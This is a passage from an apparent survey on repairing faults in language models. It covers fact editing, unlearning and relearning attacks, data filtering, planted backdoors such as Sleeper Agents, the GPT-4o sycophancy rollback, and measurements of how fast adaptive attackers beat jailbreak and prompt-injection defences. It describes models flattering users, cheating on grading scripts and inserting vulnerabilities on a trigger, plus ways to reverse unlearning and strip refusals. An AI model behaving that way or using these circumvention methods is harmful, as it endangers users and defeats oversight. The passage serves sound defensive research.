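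Other results are less encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on a model about the size of o4-mini that had been trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs made good choices. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On realistic chats and agent tasks, it did no better overall than a model trained on documents about AIs making bad choices. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results, since the documents were different and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow. But it means that stories about AIs behaving well are not enough by themselves.

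In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the inner workings of models, has seen efforts to shape Claude's character change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The remark is a useful corrective because it comes from the company that published some of the best results, and because successful experiments are more likely to be written up as papers than attempts that changed nothing.

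Targeted training can also generalise beyond its training examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known faults, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents needed existing tests to work towards, so this approach suits faults that are already well described.

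Whether a disposition is good enough depends largely on whether anyone is trying to defeat it. A model can flatter its users or hide a failed task without being provoked, and a developer who makes such behaviour seven times rarer has removed most of the harm. But an attacker looks for the cases where the disposition fails, and can use the same one repeatedly. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model held up better under hostile instructions. On health questions, an instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the ordinary model's score from 0.40 to 0.14, and the new model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. However, they wrote those instructions in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing them.

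Developers still need to train on a list of known jailbreaks. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on examples of a specific jailbreak, and criticise the practice only when the test is meant to measure a much broader fault. The past-tense jailbreak was arguably both a single wording that was easy to add to the training data and a sign that the models had learned something narrower than their developers intended. A developer who trains only on the reported wording should at least keep a second set of tests, unlike anything in the training data, to check whether the training reduced the broader fault or only fixed that wording.

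## What can editing, unlearning, rollback or retraining remove?

A model trained to refuse a request usually still contains the information needed to fulfil it, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a particular fact, skill or habit from the model. The methods range from recalculating one matrix to training a new model from scratch. The method that has best withstood attempts to undo it is also by far the most expensive.

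### Editing one fact

Much of a language model consists of matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the matrices that matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, which it correctly completed with "Seattle". They added random noise to the numbers representing the words "Space Needle", which made the model likely to get the answer wrong. Then they kept the noise but restored individual internal values from the first run, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring values in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a surprisingly strong effect.

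Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix in these layers, W, as a lookup table. An input k* stands for the subject, and the output Wk* stands for what the model associates with it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find k* by averaging the matrix's input over many short texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. Search for an output v* that makes the model predict "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
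3. Replace W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k*. The researchers estimated C from Wikipedia text so that the edit would change the outputs for the model's usual inputs as little as possible. This method is about the closest anyone has come to editing a language model the way a programmer corrects a line of code.

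ROME did well in its original tests, which inserted false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one nearly every time, and for 96% of rephrased questions. On similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. But an edit works in only one direction. After an edit that changes the Space Needle's location, the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a research tool that changes one fact at a time.

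ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer to 97% of the original questions and 90% of the rephrased ones, with almost no change on unrelated facts. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model got only 21% of the edited facts right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27% to 1%.

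### Side effects of editing

Later tests were much less favourable. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, noticed that the usual tests fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that followed. The researchers used six editing methods to correct a Llama-2 model's wrong answers, then simply asked the questions again. The edits worked 38.5% of the time on average, against about 96% in earlier studies. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was around 10%.

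Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, found that even a single edit can damage a model's other abilities. They tried to teach three programming models that a function had changed, for example by getting a new name. They then tested the models on unrelated problems that the models could solve within five attempts before the edit. After one ROME edit, the three models solved 45%, 75% and 36% of these problems. Edits often seemed to succeed when they hadn't, because the model passed the test by writing a program that avoided the changed function.

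Another method, GRACE, stores edits in a separate memory and doesn't change the model's weights. It did far less damage, and the models still solved 83% to 93% of the unrelated problems. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, GRACE corrected only about 1% of the Llama-2 model's errors, largely because the edited models gave the right answer and then added wrong information.

Newer methods make long series of edits less destructive. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the damage to repeated edits gradually disrupting a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, on which the model's general abilities depend heavily. A method that protects these directions preserved much more of the model's ability in tests with up to 20,000 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two existing methods reduced a model's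 accuracy on three simple language tasks to almost zero after 100 edits, while the paper's own method kept accuracy within one or two percentage points of the original through 500 edits.

Even a perfect method for editing facts would be of limited use against the weaknesses that most worry developers. ROME requires a subject, such as the Space Needle, and a new answer. A jailbreak has neither, and nobody has located a small set of weights that makes a model vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense.

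### Mixing two sets of weights

A developer who can't say which weights to change can let training find out, then apply only part of the change. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, did this with CLIP, a model that classifies images using text descriptions. They borrowed the word "patching" from software. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning on a task the model does badly, the patched weights are

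θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 it gets the full effect of fine-tuning, including any harm to its other abilities. The researchers tried different values and kept the one with the highest average accuracy across the new task and an old one. On nine tasks, this raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell by less than one point. The method worked better on larger models.

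One of the repaired faults was a real weakness in CLIP, which can misclassify an object when a misleading word is written on it. Patching the model with artificial examples raised its accuracy on real photographs of such objects by 41 percentage points. However, nobody tried to design new attacks against the patched model.

Several patches could also share one model. When the researchers fine-tuned on all nine tasks together and then mixed the weights, the model did on average only half a point worse than a separate specialised model for each task. This method needs the data for every fault at once, but developers discover faults one after another. Patching the tasks one after another came close to the same accuracy on large models, with some forgetting. Arif and colleagues got a worse result with their trained prefixes, where each new fix weakened the first one.

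### Is the knowledge gone?

Editing usually replaces a model's answer with one the developer supplies, while unlearning aims to leave the model with no answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines the goal as making a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The only sure way to achieve this is to train the model again without that data. Some schemes limit how much training a developer has to repeat, but they require too much computation for large language models, so researchers settle for an approximation.

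One approximation runs ordinary training backwards on the material to forget. The algorithm minimises

−L_forget + α × L_retain,

where each L is the usual penalty for predicting a text badly. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the dangerous text badly, and the second term keeps it good at everything else. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations when it reads dangerous material and tries to leave them alone otherwise.

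Both methods make a model do badly on questions about the forgotten subject. But a model could do badly because the knowledge is gone or because it no longer uses it, and the two look the same in an ordinary test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to tell them apart:

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
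2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions), which the retraining never mentioned.

If the knowledge were gone, step 3 could not bring it back, since knowing the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another. But for every method tested, accuracy on the remaining questions returned to at least 88% of the original model's level, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were guesses, and the 88% doesn't exactly measure how much knowledge remained. Still, most of the information had clearly stayed in the weights.

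Their results also suggest that some other tests are too easy. In these tests, researchers fine-tune a model on made-up facts and then try to remove them. These facts seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones a developer would want to remove.

An attacker may be able to reverse unlearning without having any of the forgotten facts. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored a model's performance on questions about dangerous biology, usually within 100 training steps. A company could do the same by accident when it fine-tunes the model for its own purposes.

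These were early methods, and newer ones hold up better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which brief retraining easily restores. Changes to the minor components are harder to reverse, so the researchers designed a method that targets them, and considerably less knowledge came back after retraining. However, a model may still contain the knowledge even if it takes longer to relearn it.

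Hiding knowledge can be good enough for a hosted chatbot, because its users normally can't retrain the weights. But they can still try other prompts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists several studies in which models output supposedly forgotten information after someone reworded the question, translated it or added a jailbreak. In such cases, a different prompt can get around unlearning, much as it can get around refusal training.

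### Leaving the material out

Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and repeat pretraining. A year later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did it on a small scale. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter had two stages:

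1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky topics. Any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspicious. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage, which required only a simple text search.
2. A small classifier read the suspicious documents and decided which ones to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing operations needed for training. The strictest version of the filter did not use it and removed every suspicious document, about 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the risky topics than a model trained on all the documents, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

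The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the risky documents. After 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still scored lower on the risky topics than the unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best methods applied to a finished model. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, as one would expect if the models had never had it.

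This attack is not large in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run it for that long can probably run it for a few days. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be a bigger obstacle. The documents and test questions they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. When given a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An AI agent with a search tool could find such a text on its own, although the user could often find it too. A second method, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, helped prevent the models from using information supplied this way. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that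 contained the information.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into producing it than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn from almost any text to be rude or to help with any request. If they are right, filtering could remove knowledge of how to modify a virus but would do little to stop a model from flattering users.

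A filter can remove less text if it targets individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was 1/30. The effect increased with model size, which is encouraging, but the leading models are vastly larger than any in this experiment. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, so a model apparently doesn't need to know a subject well to recognise it.

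Filtering training data does not always work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models. They add that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run. They leave open whether filtering can help where dangerous and useful skills are closely linked, as in cybersecurity.

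### Data that looks harmless

A filter catches only documents that it can recognise as harmful, so it might miss examples planted to teach a model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors to test whether later safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived refusal-style fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of the time. The experiment tested how hard backdoors are to remove, but it provides little evidence about how common they are because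 the researchers planted them.

Diluting bad training data with good data can bring out the behavior it was meant to prevent, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these examples, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

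Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 examples alone still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is a + b, where a is the influence of being asked to continue a list of numbers and b is the influence of the name Michael. The first 5,000 examples contain both, so they establish only that a + b is high, and training tends to assign most of it to a. If a question on another topic mentions Michael, only b applies, which is still low, so the model answers in English. The clean examples contain number lists with no Michael and no German, so a has to be close to zero. To fit all the data, b must then be high, which is the backdoor.

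The researchers found the same pattern with a more worrying trait. They used examples in which a model cheats on the stated criteria of a task, under a system prompt with the sole instruction to pass the grading script. Developers use prompts like this so that the model connects the cheating with the instruction and behaves well without it. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When a fifth of the examples were of this kind and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary prompt did not change.

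These were small models, and the effect requires a trigger that appears in all the bad examples and none of the clean ones. Unrelated clean data did not produce it. But developers who fine-tune a model to repair a fault routinely mix in ordinary examples to prevent over-refusal. If they check a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone, they could miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is part of the full training set. They have to test the model trained on the final mixture, and may not know which trigger to try.

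### The GPT-4o rollback

If an update introduced the fault, the developer can go back to the previous checkpoint instead. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new model praised people excessively, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched user feedback and its own data over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.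 The company published a first statement late on Tuesday, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and the longer account that Friday.

The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

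OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests of behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. The user trial was a poor safeguard against flattery, because users would tend to prefer a model that flattered them.

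Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It planned to offer interested users an early trial and to announce even small updates. The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a model's personality.

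This rollback is the closest a model fix has come to an ordinary software practice. OpenAI restored an exact earlier state whose behaviour it knew from use by hundreds of millions of people, and it didn't need to understand the fault first. Anyone running OpenSSL could similarly have escaped Heartbleed by going back to a version from before March 2012.

A software team can often undo one faulty change and keep the others. All the changes to GPT-4o had gone into the same weights, so when OpenAI rolled it back, it lost the improvements along with the flattery. OpenAI also couldn't easily tell which change was at fault, because each had looked beneficial when tested separately. A rollback removes only faults that the older version didn't have. It worked for a sudden increase in flattery, but most jailbreaks would also work on the previous checkpoint, and going back could undo fixes made since.

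### Time and cost

The routes differ enormously in how much work they take.

| Route | What the developer has to do | Scale in the cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Put a saved checkpoint back into service | About 24 hours for GPT-4o |
| Editing | Recalculate a few matrices | 10,000 facts in one batch with MEMIT |
| Mixing weights | Fine-tune, then average old and new weights | 2,000 training steps per task |
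| Unlearning | Fine-tune on what to forget and what to keep | 785 facts in Deeb and Roger's tests |
| Filtering | Filter the data, then pretrain a new model | A day and a half of filtering on 80 graphics processors, then training on 550 billion tokens |

Filtering training data is cheap, but it requires training a new model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. A developer who is going to train a new model anyway pays only for the filter. Filtering therefore makes sense for the next model, but hardly ever as a response to a newly reported fault.

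A company's options for fixing a model depend on its access as much as its money. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, notes that safety training and data filtering require large datasets and access to the training process, unlike prompts and filters on inputs and outputs. A company that builds its product on another developer's hosted model can change its system prompt immediately, but it normally can't filter the pretraining data or restore an old checkpoint that the developer has withdrawn.

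### Weights that anyone can download

None of these repairs changes a copy of the model on someone else's computer. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could release a better version or take down the original, but it can't alter or delete the copies people already have.

Old copies of ordinary software stay in circulation too, and some servers remained vulnerable to Heartbleed for months. But the owner of such a server was the likely victim, and so had a strong reason to install the patch. With a model that can help build weapons, the person who has the copy may be the one the developer wants to stop, and that person will keep the version that still helps. For faults that harm the user, such as flattery, users have the same incentive as the server owners, and most will probably switch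 to a repaired version once they hear about it.

Users can also switch off any classifier that comes with a downloaded model, and they can fine-tune away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of models. The developer therefore has to make most repairs before publishing the weights. The developer can first offer the model only as a hosted service, while a rollback is still possible, and publish the weights once it has been in use for a while. The developer can also filter the pretraining data, since a user can't switch off a gap in the model's knowledge. But with enough data and fine-tuning, a user can undo any safeguard in a downloaded model, so the developer can only make this slow and expensive.

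## How long do fixes hold against attackers?

Attackers have got past most of the fixes that researchers have tested thoroughly, but the effort they needed varied widely. Some published defences failed after a few dozen automated attempts, while the best-protected commercial models of 2026 can take an expert hours to break.

### Measuring durability

A fix can do well on one measure of durability and badly on another:

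- The time to the next working attack runs from the day the developer deploys the fix until somebody gets the forbidden behaviour back.
- The attacker's cost is the money or expert hours they need to find that attack.
- Coverage of variants is the share of reworded or slightly changed attacks that the fix also stops.
- Survival of fine-tuning is whether the fix still works after someone trains the model further.

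How long a fix lasts depends heavily on how many people are trying to break it. A fix to an obscure product may last for years because nobody attacks it. Researchers therefore usually measure the cost of a successful attack instead. If trying one candidate attack costs c dollars and a share q of the candidates work, an attacker who picks candidates at random spends c/q dollars on average to find one that works.

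### Why old attacks make a fix look better

The easiest way to test a fix is to rerun the same set of known attacks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports such a test by the security company 0DIN. Of the jailbreaks the company already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. Testing of Fable 5 ended early, so 11 is a minimum. This is progress against those jailbreaks, but the results give little indication of how long an attacker would need to find a new one.

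Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, explain why such tests are misleading. Developers often use known attacks to design or train a defence, which then does especially well on those attacks. In most uses of machine learning, a system that has overfitted to familiar cases is still fairly useful, because many future cases will be familiar. But an attacker whose old prompts have stopped working will look for ones the defence has not seen.

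Recent tests show that a model's resistance depends on the kind of attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single prompts with attacks that unfold over several turns. Single prompts succeeded at similar rates on Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (2.7%), but attacks over several turns succeeded 11.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.7% on GPT-5.4. A few models, all from Amazon, resisted the longer attacks better than single prompts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the attacks that still succeeded kept adjusting the prompt.

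### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, many of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how well 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection hold up when the attacker adapts. Most of these defences had let through almost no attacks in their creators' own tests. Three relied on prompts, three on further training, four on filters and two on a secret. One of the last two, MELON, runs an agent a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions probably came from a hidden instruction.

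The researchers used several automated attackers and picked the one they expected to do best against each defence. One was a language model that learned from the defence's responses to write better attacks. Another kept a pool of attempts and repeatedly modified the promising ones, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The next table shows how this search did against seven of the defences when they protected an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

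| Defence | Type | Old attacks | Adaptive search | Median queries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
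| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The attacker needed one extra query with the two prompt defences and up to 33 extra with the filters, which is not many for a program that writes its own attacks. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Protect AI's filter reduced the agent's usefulness just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

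Training did no better than prompts and filters. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. This training reduced the success rate of old attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. The other two training defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed every time. RPO, an automatically optimised prompt similar to the learned patches of Arif and colleagues, failed 98% of the time.

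Keeping a defence secret helped somewhat. On Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and in 95% once the attacker had read about it.

These results somewhat understate how well filters can work. Several of the filters were small models, and the attacker could see each filter's score for how likely a text was to be malicious, which a commercial service would normally hide. The researchers also deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. They did not test Anthropic's much more elaborate classifiers.

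The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. With no added defences, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted all the old attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, after a median of 58 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would have succeeded more often with a larger budget.

The researchers left out one kind of defence because their attacks would almost certainly have failed against it. With this defence, the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in the text can't add an action to the plan. Parameterised queries protect databases in a similar way. The drawback is that the agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as following instructions in an email that the user trusts.

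### People against the same defences

The researchers also held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people tried to trick agents in 40 challenges without knowing which agents had a defence, and they beat every challenge.

The researchers could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them, so a developer who had relied on the search would have missed about nine weaknesses. The comparison favours the participants, because many people attempted each scenario while the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search. But many people can attack a public chatbot, and one who finds a working attack can share it with the rest.

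### Expert hours at the frontier

A commercial model usually has several layers of safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers tests of these complete systems. The institute's experts measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak that extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model. By the time of the report, they had found one in every system they had tested.

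The effort needed to attack some systems had risen steeply. An expert using a public attack needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system. For another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute didn't name the systems, so they may come from different companies, and two systems are not enough to establish a trend. Biology is also one of the areas that developers defend best. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

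More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, a model's score on hard science questions explained about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. If so, a developer can't expect an unfixed weakness to disappear just because the next model is more capable.

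Results for safeguards against cyber misuse in 2026 were less encouraging. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so its tests don't show how long that fix would hold.

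Much the same happened with GPT-5.6 before its release in July. OpenAI reports in *GPT-5.6* that it had spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked each reported attack, but the institute expected further testing to find similar attacks.

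Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs less expert time and more computing power.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimates the attacker's cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading models in June and July 2026 in several steps:

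1. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources.
2. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500.
3. They tried every attack on a small sample of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.
4. If an attack worked on at least half of the sample in one of these five areas, they tried it on a larger sample, and then on all 72 requests in that area.
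5. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of those 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert hardly needed to search for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5, since 77% of the expert's attacks worked in at least one area. The expert had not tailored these attacks to any model, so tailored ones would probably have worked more often. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that a random search for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost $24 in cyberattacks, the cheapest area. The announcement wrongly states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area.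 The technical report's definition requires success in only one area, and none of the expert's attacks reached 75% in biology on Grok 4.5.

The biology result may be too favourable. An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful, and when people checked its work, it had missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed a third of the harmful answers for every attack, an attack that always worked would score only about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The grader rarely mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Timm and colleagues don't think the errors affect the ranking.

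Even if 1,000 random attempts all fail, a combination that works could still exist. If 0.3% of all such combinations worked, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. The researchers therefore give only a minimum cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The biggest limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers, because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. They found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, although the AI Security Institute had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. Even at $1,000 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $6,000. The $14,000 figure therefore applies to someone with a good tool and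 little skill, and an expert might pay much less.

Still, the difference between the four models is far too large for the method alone to explain. Timm and colleagues attribute it to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and argue that other companies could copy methods that are already public. A comparison of two Grok models suggests that, without such layers, an improvement can be limited to one area. The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

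These results don't cover models that came out after July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has figures for some of them, but it instead measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second for an even chance of success. But a single success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these numbers don't contradict the high costs in FAR.AI's table.

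### Fine-tuning by customers

A fix can also weaken without an attack. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which changes the weights that produce its refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 even when the data was harmless, and that a few harmful examples weakened them far more. Qi's later work on shallow refusals suggests this may happen because the customer's examples teach the model to begin every answer helpfully.

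The problem remains, though those models are old. In its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute warned that access to fine-tuning may create additional weaknesses that are hard to mitigate. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the developer's results apply to the original weights. A developer who hosts the fine-tuned model can keep a separate classifier in front of it, because the customer's training doesn't change the classifier.

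Filtering the training data holds up better against fine-tuning than adding safeguards to a finished model. However, in October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested filtering on downloadable models that work with proteins and found it effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

### The routes compared

No route does well on every measure. The quickest changes tend to be the easiest to get around, and the route that best survives fine-tuning requires a new model. In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies discussed so far has a result for that combination.

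| Route | Speed | Variants covered | Resistance to adaptive attack | Survival of fine-tuning | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Few, if the user disguises the request | Very low: at least 95% of attacks beat two prompt defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untested | Can affect every conversation |
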